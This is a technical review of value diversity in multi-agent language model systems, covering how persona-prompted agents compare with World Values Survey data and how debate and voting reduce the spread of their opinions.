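# Compositional and emergent value diversity in multi-agent language model systems

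## What is the difference between diverse agents and a diverse output?

A multi-agent language model system puts one question to several language models, or to several copies of one model, and combines what they write into a single result. Engineers use such systems to solve mathematical problems and to check the work of other AI systems. Social scientists and designers of public consultations use them to stand in for a group of people who disagree. They give the models different nationalities, jobs or opinions and expect the result to reflect that variety.

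Diversity among the agents and diversity in the output are separate quantities, and a system can have plenty of one and none of the other. Five agents with five different nationalities may all give the same answer from the start. They may start with different answers and converge as they read one another's messages. Or they may still disagree at the end, and a vote then keeps only the most common answer.

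### Agents and the ways of combining them

An agent is a language model that is given instructions and that answers and exchanges messages as a member of a group. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from plain language models in *Voting or Consensus?* by their planning, tool use and memory from one message to the next. The backbone is the model an agent runs on. Members of a single-backbone group all run on the same model under different instructions, while members of a mixed group run on different models.

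Those instructions often include a persona, the identity the agent has to adopt, which can be as short as a nationality. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave each of their 25 agents a role, a starting opinion and a disposition ("firm" or "open") that determined whether the agent received a confirmation-bias instruction. But a persona is an input and doesn't guarantee what the agent will answer. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) first tests whether agents with personas from real survey respondents express their assigned values at all, and then whether they keep them.

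Designers usually combine agents by debate, voting or summarization. The common form of debate goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers alone. The program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and requests an updated response, repeating this for a set number of rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats majority voting as a debate with zero rounds, in which the program collects the first answers and returns the most frequent one. In summarization, another model reads what the agents wrote and produces one text. For example, Modular Pluralism, a system described in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), uses a summary model to merge the outputs of several community-specific models into an answer covering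 several views.

Many systems chain these steps, typically a debate followed by a vote. Others use a consensus protocol, in which the agents debate until a set share of them (more than half, two thirds, or all) agree. The order of the steps affects diversity. *L-MAD* (2026), which tests debate formats for legal reasoning, notes that consensus requires agents to converge over the rounds, while voting keeps their lines of reasoning separate until the last step. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) likewise reports that in optimization tasks, agents' solutions grow more similar after a single round of reading one another's complete solutions, but stay diverse if the agents work separately and a selection follows.

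### One question, three stages

In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) asked agents with national personas a survey question about whether the European Union should admit Ukraine within the next ten years. The agents all ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, and worked in groups of five. Each agent first answered privately, then joined a discussion run by a chat manager, another agent that chose who would write next. The Bulgarian agent argued for admission, citing regional stability and trade, while the Italian agent argued against it, citing corruption and the strain on EU resources. The chat manager summarized the exchange and reported a group opinion, and each agent then answered once more in private.

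The experiment offers three places to measure diversity:

- Compositional diversity is how much the agents' answers differ when each answers alone.
- Post-interaction diversity is how much the agents' own answers differ after they have read or debated one another's.
- Emergent diversity is the range of values in what the system puts out after debate, voting or summarization.

The group opinion belongs to the system and the agents' last private answers belong to its members, even though both came from the same discussion. A group can report a single opinion while several members privately hold a different one. At the first stage, Baltaji and colleagues dropped agents whose private answer did not fit the survey data for their country, and they picked groups to cover different levels of disagreement. The initial variety was partly a result of this selection, so the experiment is informative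 about what happens to variety but much less so about how much of it personas create.

Few papers use these three terms. Baltaji and colleagues call the private stages "onboarding" and "reflection". *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats value diversity as a property of the whole system. It compares a "static" system with the same system after "social exposure" and studies a collective budget vote separately. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) divides deliberation into "representation", "aggregation" and "revision", meaning updates to the result when people's views change. Fadel and colleagues call a fall in the spread of answers "opinion homogenization", while *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "stance homogenization". Two papers that report a loss of diversity may therefore have measured it at different stages.

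### A worked example

Shannon entropy puts a number on such a spread. If a share $p_i$ of the agents gives answer $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in units of bits. Entropy is zero when all agents agree, and for five agents it peaks at 2.32 bits, when each gives a different answer. The Ukraine question offered only "favor" and "oppose", which caps five agents at a 3–2 split and 0.97 bits. Suppose it had a third option, admission only after reforms, and that two agents favor admission, two want reforms first and one opposes. Each of the larger camps contributes 0.53 bits (0.4 times the logarithm of 1/0.4) and the lone opponent 0.46, for a total of 1.52. Now let the debate move both reformers into the camp in favor.

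| Stage | Result | Entropy | Kind of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents answer alone | 2–2–1 | 1.52 bits | Compositional |
| Agents answer after debate | 4–1 | 0.72 bits | Post-interaction |
| Majority vote | One answer | 0 bits | Emergent |
| Summary reporting "four to one" | Two views, weighted 4 to 1 | 0.72 bits | Emergent |
| Summary giving both views equal room | Two views, weighted equally | 1 bit | Emergent |

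Diversity fell from 1.52 bits in the first answers to zero after the vote. The debate removed 0.80 bits and the vote removed the other 0.72, but someone who compared only the first answers with the vote might attribute the whole fall to the debate. A vote before the debate would have ended in a tie, and under the rule that Kaesberg and colleagues use, the agents discuss for another round and vote again after a tie.

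Any procedure that returns a single label, such as the vote, scores zero whether the agents split 5–0 or 3–2, so the score carries no information about the agents. For a summary, the score depends on how the researcher counts views in a text. A summary that gives both camps equal space scores as *more* diverse than the agents' final answers, because it gives a lone opponent's view half of the text. No summary of the final positions will mention reforms, since no agent still held that view. A summarizer would need the agents' first answers to recover it.

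Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart two answers are, which is why other studies use variance or distance measures. It doesn't depend on who holds which view either, so if the agents for two countries swapped opinions, the score would stay the same. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still reproduces the overall 50–50 split but misstates each group by 60 percentage points. Studies therefore need to measure value alignment, which is how closely an agent's answers match those of the human group it represents, as well as diversity.

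### What "output diversity" can mean

So far, "output" has meant one text or label from one run on one question. People who call an output diverse may mean something broader.

They may mean that one output contains several views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model "Overton pluralistic" if its response covers every reasonable answer to a question, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable. They may instead mean that outputs differ over repeated runs. Sorensen and colleagues speak of "distributional" pluralism when a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. (Their remaining category, "steerable" pluralism, is the ability to reflect a given perspective faithfully, which is what a persona demands of a single agent.)

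Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with a city that is considering more car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. One system could write the same text every time, setting out all three positions. It would cover every position without varying between runs. Another could present a single position in each run, chosen with odds of 50, 30 and 20. Over a thousand runs it would match the split among residents, but each reader would see only one position. Variation between runs can also come from randomness in how a model generates text rather than from different values, so it counts as value diversity only after it is compared with what people think.

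When a group decides many questions, its output can be diverse in the sense that different sides win on different questions. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, consider a fixed bloc of 51% of voters who agree on everything. If the most popular option wins each time, the bloc gets its way in every decision and the other 49% in none. The paper looks for voting rules under which a group that always agrees gets its way in a share of decisions at least proportional to its size. In its example, if a fifth of a university department works on one topic and votes for candidates in it, at least one hire every five years should be in that topic.

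A fixed rule of this kind can score very well on balance across questions while failing both other tests, because each decision adopts only one option and a second run on the same votes gives the same decisions. By contrast, the text that lists every position on car-free streets covers all views but makes no decision, so no side ever prevails. The property a designer should want depends on the use. A briefing for a city council needs coverage, a simulated opinion poll needs the right frequencies, and a standing body that makes decisions every week needs balance over time.

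### Questions without an answer key

On an arithmetic problem, losing diversity can be entirely beneficial, because the answers that disappear may be the wrong ones. Sela (2026) argues in *Preserving Disagreement* that the opposite is true of policy questions, where the system is useful for finding out where different values lead. Sela uses the term "artificial consensus" for a group settling on one option regardless of its members' assigned values. Fadel and colleagues chose four contested topics so that nobody could mistake convergence for the discovery of a truth. They point out that once every agent holds the same position, polling the group yields no more than polling one agent.

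Diverse output matters more when agents represent real people. On Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues run, an agent interviews its user and then joins discussions in the user's absence. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had a substantial profile of their user to draw on. The platform ran on a Gemini 3 Flash model, though some users connected their own agents. Fifty-four people had a delegate in that discussion, but the delegates probably expressed far fewer than 54 distinct views, and a fair voting rule applied afterwards could not have restored the missing ones.

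Separating the stages also helps in choosing a fix. Sela identifies two sources of artificial consensus. Agents built on the same backbone model share its leanings before the debate starts, and agents with minority values give way during it. Using different models might help with the shared leanings, and changing the debate protocol might help keep minority agents from giving way.

A serious counterargument is that agreement is often the purpose of a discussion. Du and colleagues designed debate to reach "a single common answer". On arithmetic problems in 2023, with agents running on a ChatGPT model, accuracy rose from 67% for one agent to 82% after debate, compared with 69% for a majority vote. Later results are less favorable to debate. With five agents on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, Choi and colleagues found that a plain vote averaged 77% accuracy over seven benchmarks, while the best debate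 format averaged 74%. *L-MAD* found that the better method depended on the model, with consensus generally ahead for models of 30 billion parameters or more and voting ahead at 8 billion.

For questions of value, the argument for agreement is practical. The European Union will either admit Ukraine or not, and a list of opinions does not decide it. Low and colleagues chose a single consensus statement for Habermolt because a group can act on one, unlike the map of opinion clusters that the consultation platform Pol.is draws. Agreement among people can also be good in itself. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews trials of the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements from participants' written opinions. In those trials, the system was better than human mediators at finding common ground, and groups ended less divided than they began. *Accountable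 Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's reply that Jürgen Habermas, the system's namesake, never held that deliberation should aim at consensus.

We cannot assume that the results of the trials with people also hold for simulated groups. Participants in those trials read and criticized the statements and could change their minds. When five agents converge, the Bulgarians or Italians they represent have not been persuaded. Wan and colleagues also stress that a group may agree because it has considered all the evidence or because it has dropped the awkward parts. In their tests with GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, discussion erased up to 72% of the facts that mattered most to the issue, and readers cannot detect this loss from the final answer alone. A system can also give a decision-maker something to act on while keeping the disagreement visible. *EJAI* (2026), a tool for public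 arguments over data centers, gives two personas the same evidence, has one respond to the other, and presents their exchange in a "deliberation matrix", leaving the judgment to the public.

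## How diverse are culturally grounded agents before they interact?

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues measured the compositional diversity of agents from different countries by having each agent separately answer the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral, religious, political and social attitudes. They instructed each agent to answer as a respondent from a particular country, such as Brazil, according to that country's typical values. They left out other personal details, such as jobs, ages and life stories, to measure what the backbone already associates with a country.

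The survey's seventh wave has 260 items about values, with answers collected from 57 countries between 2017 and 2020. Xu and colleagues kept 223 items and dropped 37 about the details of daily life. Each item's options are ordered, so they can be coded as numbers. The main experiment used agents for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, five countries with large real differences. Country is a sensible unit for this survey. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that country separates groups of respondents more than the other demographic variables in its analysis.

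### From survey answers to scores

Alignment and diversity both rest on one distance. Let $x$ and $y$ be two lists of answers to the same $K$ items, and let $\Delta_k$ be the largest possible difference on item $k$, which is 3 on a four-point scale. The distance between the lists is

$$\mathrm{Div}(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}{\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

It equals 0 when the lists match and 1 when they sit at opposite ends of every scale. For value alignment, Xu and colleagues compare the answers of agent $i$, written $x^{(i)}$, with $\mu^{(i)}$, the most common answer to each item among survey respondents from that agent's country. They then average over the $N$ agents:

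$$\mathrm{Alignment}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\mathrm{Div}(x^{(i)},\mu^{(i)})\right]$$

For diversity they compare the agents with one another. Pairwise diversity is the average distance over all pairs:

$$D_P=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Div}(x^{(i)},x^{(j)})$$

Structural diversity averages only the $N-1$ links of the minimum spanning tree (MST), the set of links that connects all the agents at the lowest total distance:

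$$D_S=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathrm{MST}}\mathrm{Div}(x^{(i)},x^{(j)})$$

The human reference comes from applying the same two formulas to the five countries' most common answers. All scores below are on a 0 to 100 scale.

Suppose agents A, B and C answer three four-point items with (1,2,4), (2,4,4) and (1,2,3). The largest possible distance is $\sqrt{9+9+9}$, or 5.20.

| Pair | Differences on the three items | Distance | Score |
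|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2, 0 | 2.24 | 43.0 |
| A and C | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 19.2 |
| B and C | 1, 2, 1 | 2.45 | 47.1 |

Pairwise diversity is the average of the three scores, 36.5. The spanning tree keeps the two shortest links, A–C and A–B, so structural diversity is 31.1. If a fourth agent joins and copies A exactly, pairwise diversity falls by about a fifth, to 28.6, and structural diversity falls by a third, to 20.8. Structural diversity is therefore more sensitive to agents that add nothing new.

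### Eighteen backbones against the survey

Xu and colleagues ran the five-country system on 18 backbones from six model families, released between July 2024 and April 2026. All 18 systems had lower pairwise diversity than the human survey reference, which scored 44.07. The highest-scoring system, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 36.12.

| Family | Oldest model tested | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
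| GPT | GPT-4o mini: 25.46 | GPT-5 mini: 31.43 | GPT-5.4: 25.06 |
| Claude | 3.5 Haiku: 28.85 | Sonnet 4.5: 26.57 | Opus 4.7: 28.44 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 36.12 | 3 Flash: 33.21 | 3.1 Flash-Lite: 32.55 |
| Grok | Grok 3: 25.18 | Grok 4: 30.60 | Grok 4.3: 27.42 |
| Qwen | 2.5-32B: 20.44 | 3-32B: 24.61 | 3.5-27B: 29.82 |
| Llama | 3.1-70B: 34.98 | 3.3-70B: 33.21 | 4 Scout: 23.60 |

The Gemini 2.5 Pro system scored 29.60 on structural diversity, 25% below the human reference of 39.37. This gap is larger than the 18% gap on the pairwise measure because the distances between countries in the survey are more even than those between agents.

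Newer models do not consistently produce more diversity. Scores rise with each release only in the Qwen family, and they fall with each release in the Gemini and Llama families. The table is a weak test of whether *capability* matters, though, because it compares models of different sizes, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was Google's large model, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap one.

### Why good alignment does not guarantee diversity

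Across the 18 systems, the correlation between alignment and pairwise diversity was only −0.12, although one might expect agents that represent their countries well to differ from one another about as much as the countries do. With so few systems, the 95% interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so there could be a moderate relationship in either direction, and models from one family are hardly independent observations. The result is good evidence that alignment cannot be used as a proxy for diversity, but much weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

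Alignment and diversity can diverge even on a single item. Suppose most people in one country answer 1 on a four-point scale and most people in another answer 4. If the two agents answer 2 and 3, each is one step off, so alignment is 67. Diversity is 33, although the countries score 100. If the majorities instead answer 2 and 3 and the agents answer 1 and 4, alignment is still 67, but diversity is 100 where the countries score 33. Alignment falls by the same amount whether the agents err towards the middle, which reduces diversity, or away from it, which increases diversity.

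There is also a limit on how far the scores can diverge. Because the distance obeys the triangle inequality, two agents' distance from each other can differ from their countries' distance by at most the sum of the two agents' own errors. Averaged over all pairs, this gives

$$\left|D_P^{\text{agents}}-D_P^{\text{humans}}\right|\le 2\,(1-\mathrm{Alignment})$$

A system with perfect alignment must therefore match the human diversity score of 44.07, as Xu and colleagues note. But a system with an alignment of 90 could score anywhere from about 24 to 64, a range that contains 16 of the 18 systems, so alignment constrains diversity only loosely unless it is very high.

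Xu and colleagues identify two backbones with opposite weaknesses. Grok 3's agents stayed relatively close to their countries' majority answers but gave similar answers to one another, with a diversity of 25.18. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents differed more from one another but strayed further from their countries' majority answers. A designer who chose a backbone by diversity alone would pick the Gemini model and get some disagreements that do not exist among the five countries.

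Misreading a scale could produce the same pattern. If every agent read an item backwards, the distances between them would not change, but alignment would usually fall. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) found that two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ranked European countries in reverse order on some items when the prompt gave the scale only as numbers. Labelling the ends of the scale in words stopped the reversals.

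### Changing the backbones, the countries and the number of agents

If agents on the same backbone share its leanings, mixing backbones should make a system more diverse. With 18 candidate backbones for each of five countries, there are $18^5$, or about 1.89 million, possible systems. Xu and colleagues scored all of them. Because the agents do not interact, 90 sets of answers (18 backbones times five countries) are enough to build every combination.

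Mixing backbones improved both diversity and alignment. The most diverse combination scored 1.65 points higher on diversity than the best single-backbone system, and the best-aligned one gained 1.51 points on alignment. A more balanced combination beat a comparable single-backbone system by 3.18 points on diversity and 1.21 on alignment. But the top diversity score is about 37.8, some six points below the human reference.

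Even these gains are probably overstated. The researchers found the best combinations by searching 1.89 million candidates with access to the survey results, which a designer working on a new topic would not have. Mixing backbones also adds differences unrelated to culture, since two models playing the same Chinese respondent will often answer differently. A control with five Chinese agents on five different backbones would show how much of the gain comes from this effect, but the published control runs all five on one backbone. Still, the improvement in alignment suggests that at least part of the gain is real.

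Older models show a similar limit on a different task. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with Reddit users who had judged 1,618 personal dilemmas. For the best single models, including GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. A panel that drew its answers from all the models was off by 22 points. Where people split almost evenly, the panel's error rose to about 30 points.

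The choice of countries made less difference than one might hope. Xu and colleagues took GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and tried all 11,628 ways of choosing five countries from a list of 19. The best selection scored between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the backbone, and most selections fell between 20 and 30. (The systems in their later budget vote came from the two ends of this search.)

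Adding agents did not close the gap either. Average distances tend to shrink as a group grows, because more answers occupy the same space, so the researchers compared each system with a human reference for the same number of countries. The relative gap was fairly small for small groups and grew as the number of agents rose from 2 to 19. For each group size, they used the highest score among all possible selections. This may make small groups look more diverse than they typically are, because the score for two agents is the best of 171 pairs, while only one group of 19 is possible.

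### How much of the score is sampling noise?

Randomness in text generation can make even agents with identical instructions differ. To see how much diversity arises this way, Xu and colleagues made all five agents Chinese and ran them on one backbone at a time. Over nine backbones, pairwise diversity came out between 4.57 and 15.21, and structural diversity between 3.83 and 14.28. (The main text of their paper gives the range as 6.98 to 15.21, but the full results in its appendix go lower.)

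A system with no cultural differences whatever can thus score 15. It would be a mistake, however, to subtract 15 from the best system's 36 and conclude that only 21 points are cultural. If two agents' answers vary independently around their own averages, the expected squared difference on an item is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_k-y_k)^2\right]=(\bar{x}_k-\bar{y}_k)^2+\mathrm{Var}(x_k)+\mathrm{Var}(y_k)$$

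Noise adds to the *squared* distance, so the correction must subtract squares. Even the highest of the nine noise scores, 15.21, would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36.12 only to $\sqrt{36.12^2-15.21^2}$, or about 32.8, assuming that agents for other countries are as variable as the Chinese ones. Xu and colleagues are more cautious and treat the noise scores as a point of reference instead of a correction.

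Correcting for noise lowers the agents' scores far more than the human one, because a country's most common answer comes from a large sample and would rarely change if the survey were repeated. In this example the gap would widen from about 8 points to 11. Noise also makes comparisons between model families less reliable, because the researchers ran Qwen and Llama models at a less random setting than the others. Asking each agent each question many times and using its average or most common answer would reduce the noise.

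### What the majority answer leaves out

The human reference records one answer per country for each item. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) includes survey data from Bangladesh in 2018, where 38.9% of respondents called army rule a very bad way of governing, 22.2% fairly bad, 25.9% fairly good and 13.1% very good. The reference would record only "very bad", although two respondents picked at random would give different answers about 72% of the time. Their root-mean-square distance on this item would be roughly 50 points on the 0–100 scale, more than the 44.07 that separates the five countries' majority answers over the whole survey. This is a single, contested item, but it shows how much variation within a country the reference can omit.

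The 44.07 therefore does not measure the diversity of five real people from five countries, who would also differ as individuals. The agents' shortfall against such people would very likely be larger. The majority answer is a defensible standard for an agent that acts as a country's delegate, but the wrong one for an agent that stands in for a citizen. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that when people judged cultural expectations, they disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country.

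Majority answers can also distort the differences between countries. Saha and colleagues give an American example in which the most common answer to a four-point question moved by a full step between 1987 and 1992, a distance of 33 by the formula above. But no option's share changed by more than 4.5 percentage points, and the two full distributions were only 2.4 apart on a measure of how far responses would have to move along the scale. In Bangladesh, by contrast, the share answering "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, which moved the distribution by about 25, but the most common answer stayed the same. These examples compare one country at two dates, but the same arithmetic applies to two countries at one date. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the distributions that had shifted and changed in 8.5% of the stable ones.

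So the reference of 44.07 could overstate or understate how much the five countries differ, and we can't tell which from the published scores. Finding out would require repeating the comparison with averages or full distributions.

### Comparisons with averages and full distributions

Work with country averages supports the main finding. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used ratings of 150 everyday situations from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked models to estimate each society's average rating, then compared the standard deviation across societies in the estimates and in the survey. GPT-5's estimates had 49% of the survey's spread, compared with 47% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% for GPT-5.4. Correcting for sampling noise in the survey raised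 the range to 47% to 54%.

These figures do not depend on majority answers, and the researchers averaged up to five responses per estimate, which reduces noise. A tendency to avoid the ends of the scale cannot explain the figures either, because within a single society the models spread their ratings over situations more widely than people did. The correlation between estimated and measured differences averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, so the models assigned much of the variety they produced to the wrong societies. About 70% of the respondents were students, but their averages were almost identical to those of the full sample.

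In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models the profiles of World Values Survey respondents, and found that a person's country explained more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. This can happen even if the models shrink the differences between countries, because the measure is the variance between countries divided by the total variance. Suppose that among people the variance is 1 between countries and 9 within them, so country explains 10% of the total. If a model halves the standard deviation between countries, the variance between them falls to 0.25. If the variance within countries also falls, to 0.75, country explains 25%. Country's share rises because the variance within countries has fallen by a greater factor than the variance between them.

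Both findings can therefore be true. The size of the excess is uncertain because Chen and colleagues had about 90 simulated respondents per question across as many as 63 countries, and this kind of ratio tends to be overestimated when groups are so small.

There is more direct evidence that models' answers vary too little within countries. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 on ten countries and territories. When the prompt named only a country, the variance of each model's answers, as a share of the largest variance the scale allows, was far below the human figure. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated individuals' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

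This changes how one should read the noise test. Variation between five Chinese agents is an error if each agent represents a typical Chinese respondent. But if the agents represent five ordinary Chinese people, they should differ more than they do, and perhaps on different questions.

### Would richer personas help?

Longer biographies may make agents look more varied without making them differ in the ways real people do, at least in small models. Wang simulated respondents from 30 European countries with the same two small models. With only three demographic details in the prompt, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and further details brought no consistent gain. At every level of detail, the models had almost no ability to predict how people *within* a country differ. Simply averaging neighboring countries'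 survey results, without a language model, came closer to the real country averages than any version of the simulation.

Telling agents what a person values seems to work better than giving them the person's demographics. Abels and colleagues took real respondents' answers to ten survey items, turned each answer into a descriptive sentence, and had the model answer other questions as that person. These personas predicted national averages more accurately than demographic ones did, with the largest gains for countries such as Ghana that models usually represent poorly. The answers also became more varied, but were still well short of human variety. To close most of the remaining gap, the researchers adjusted the models' probabilities for each answer to widen the spread without changing the average. This is useful for simulating a survey, but would do less for an agent that has to argue for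 a position, because the adjustment comes after the model has produced its probabilities and gives the agent no new reason to disagree.

The wording of the instruction also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) told models either to answer as if they came from a country or to predict how someone from there would answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the persona wording brought GPT-5.4's answers 0.031 closer to the human distribution than its default answers, and the prediction wording brought them 0.073 closer. Prediction also worked better for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while the wording made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models may therefore encode more about how countries differ than their role-played answers show. But wording cannot explain the whole shortfall, because Eriksson and colleagues asked for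 predictions and still found less than half the real spread.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents a country with many viewpoints rather than a single agent. It divides the population into groups by age, gender and other traits relevant to the question, generates several viewpoints within each group, and averages the resulting answer distributions. The paper tests four small open models on survey questions from 131 countries, using a distance that is zero when the predicted and surveyed distributions match. With Qwen3-14B, the distance was 0.41 when the prompt named only the country and 0.28 with the grouped viewpoints. It fell by 0.04 to 0.15 for the other three models. Weighting the groups equally worked slightly better than weighting them by population, partly because the models made larger errors on the larger groups. The method predicts a single distribution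 for the whole country, so a system built for debate would still have to decide which viewpoints get their own agents.

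## How much diversity is lost when agents read one another's answers?

In one experiment with survey questions, reading the other agents' answers lowered diversity by about 4%. In another, groups of agents that argued for ten rounds lost between 70% and 86% of the spread in their opinions. The results differ partly because of how the researchers measured spread, and partly because agents change their answers even without reading anyone else's. To separate the effect of interaction from these changes, an experiment needs a solo control, in which the same agents answer repeatedly without seeing one another's answers.

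### Five national agents see one another's survey answers

Xu and colleagues added a "social exposure" test to their survey experiment. The same five national agents first answered every item separately. In the next round, each agent received the item again with the other four agents' answers and nationalities, was told it could consider them before deciding, and gave a number. The agents exchanged no arguments.

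Every system tested, with backbones from all six model families, lost diversity after one round in which agents read one another's answers. The average loss was 1.27 points on the 0–100 scale, or roughly 4% of the average of about 29 points for the 18 systems in the original experiment. Value alignment generally rose, but by much less. The prediction had been that diversity would increase, because social identity theory suggests that contact with outsiders can strengthen people's attachment to their own group. If agents worked this way, the Brazilian agent would answer in a more distinctively Brazilian way after seeing the Chinese and Nigerian answers.

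None of the six systems returned to its starting level of diversity over five rounds. The system running on Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near the level it had reached after the first exposure, while many others kept falling, with some fluctuation. Alignment showed no consistent trend, so a designer who tracked only alignment would have missed the loss of diversity.

Xu and colleagues describe no control in which agents answer again without seeing their peers' answers, but this matters less here than it would in a debate. The prompt does not include the agent's own earlier answer, so an agent in that control would receive the original prompt again, and its answers should be about as diverse as before. A run with four random answers in the prompt would be more useful, because it would test whether agents respond to what the others answered and not just to the extra text.

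Sampling noise is a harder problem, because a drop in noise could account for the whole loss of diversity. Suppose a system scores 29 and has a noise score of 10, which is close to the average for five identical Chinese agents. Noise adds to the squared distance, so the changes have to be compared as squares. A fall in the system's score from 29 to 27.73 removes about 72 squared points, and so would a fall in its noise score from 10 to 5.3, which could happen if seeing the other answers merely made each agent less random. Less random answers would also lie closer to each country's majority answer, which fits the small rise in alignment. Xu and colleagues interpret the result as a drift towards consensus, and they may well be right, but the published scores can't rule out a drop in noise. Repeating the test with five Chinese agents that see one another's answers would help to separate the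 two explanations.

### Twenty-five agents argue for ten rounds

Fadel and colleagues gave their agents arguments to read and included a control in which agents worked alone. Each run used 25 agents on one of three small models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B). The agents discussed abortion, immigration, whether climate policy should come before economic growth, or whether politics should move to the left. Their starting opinions ranged from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), with 12 agents on each side and one neutral.

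In every round, each agent wrote two or three sentences of reasoning. From the second round on, it read its own previous text and those of its neighbors in a network. A separate model, Gemma-2-9B, then placed each text on the opinion scale without knowing which agent had written it. If $x_i$ is the position of agent $i$ and $\bar{x}$ the average position of all $N$ agents, stance variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

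It is 0 when all agents hold the same position and would be 1 if half were at one end of the scale and half at the other.

The solo control started from exactly the same first-round texts, but each agent then read only its own previous text. The loss beyond solo is the variance left in the solo run after ten rounds minus the variance left in the group:

$$C=\sigma^2_{\text{solo}}-\sigma^2_{\text{group}}$$

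Suppose variance starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.35 if the agents work alone, or to 0.1 if they discuss. Discussion then accounts for a loss of 0.25, the difference between the two runs. Without the solo run, one would attribute the full drop of 0.5 to discussion.

The researchers tested all 36 combinations of three models, four topics and three random seeds. They ran each combination alone and in three networks, for 36 solo runs and 108 group runs. Variance in the first round averaged 0.573.

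| Condition | Neighbors per agent | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss | Runs that ended below solo | Runs with one side left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0 | 0.324 | 44% | – | – |
| Small world | 6.0 | 0.165 | 70% | 31 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Two communities | 6.4–7.1 | 0.097 | 82% | 33 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Fully connected | 24 | 0.075 | 86% | 34 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

Groups ended with less variance than their solo control in 98 of 108 runs, but the solo agents also lost 44% of their variance. On average, variance fell by 0.460 in the group runs and by 0.249 in the solo runs. More than half of the loss that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to discussion therefore also happened without it. Discussion removed about two thirds of the variance that the solo agents kept.

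Almost all of the loss in the solo condition came between the first and second rounds, when variance fell to 0.315. The prompts probably explain part of this drop. Only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their opinion, so that an agent with a strong opinion had to "argue forcefully and make no concessions". Without that instruction, agents may have written more mildly without changing their minds. Fadel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but it doesn't undermine the comparison with the groups, because both conditions used the same instructions.

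Accounting for the solo control also makes the damage from interaction appear to come later. By the second round, groups had undergone 62% to 69% of their total fall in variance, and Fadel and colleagues advise collecting agents' judgments before they interact. But variance among solo agents fell almost as much in the same round. The published percentages imply a group variance of 0.25 to 0.29 at that point, not far below the solo figure of 0.315. Only about 15% to 27% of the final loss beyond solo had appeared after one exposure to other agents' answers, and the rest built up over the next eight rounds. Collecting judgments first is still good advice, but stopping a discussion after one exchange would avoid more of the harm than the raw figures suggest.

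### Movement to one side

Variance in these groups usually fell because one side shrank or disappeared, not because the agents met in the middle. In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side. All 25 agents took the identical position in 21 of those runs, and in the other 32 they differed only in strength, or some were neutral. In another 36 runs, the smaller side shrank from about 12 agents to six or fewer.

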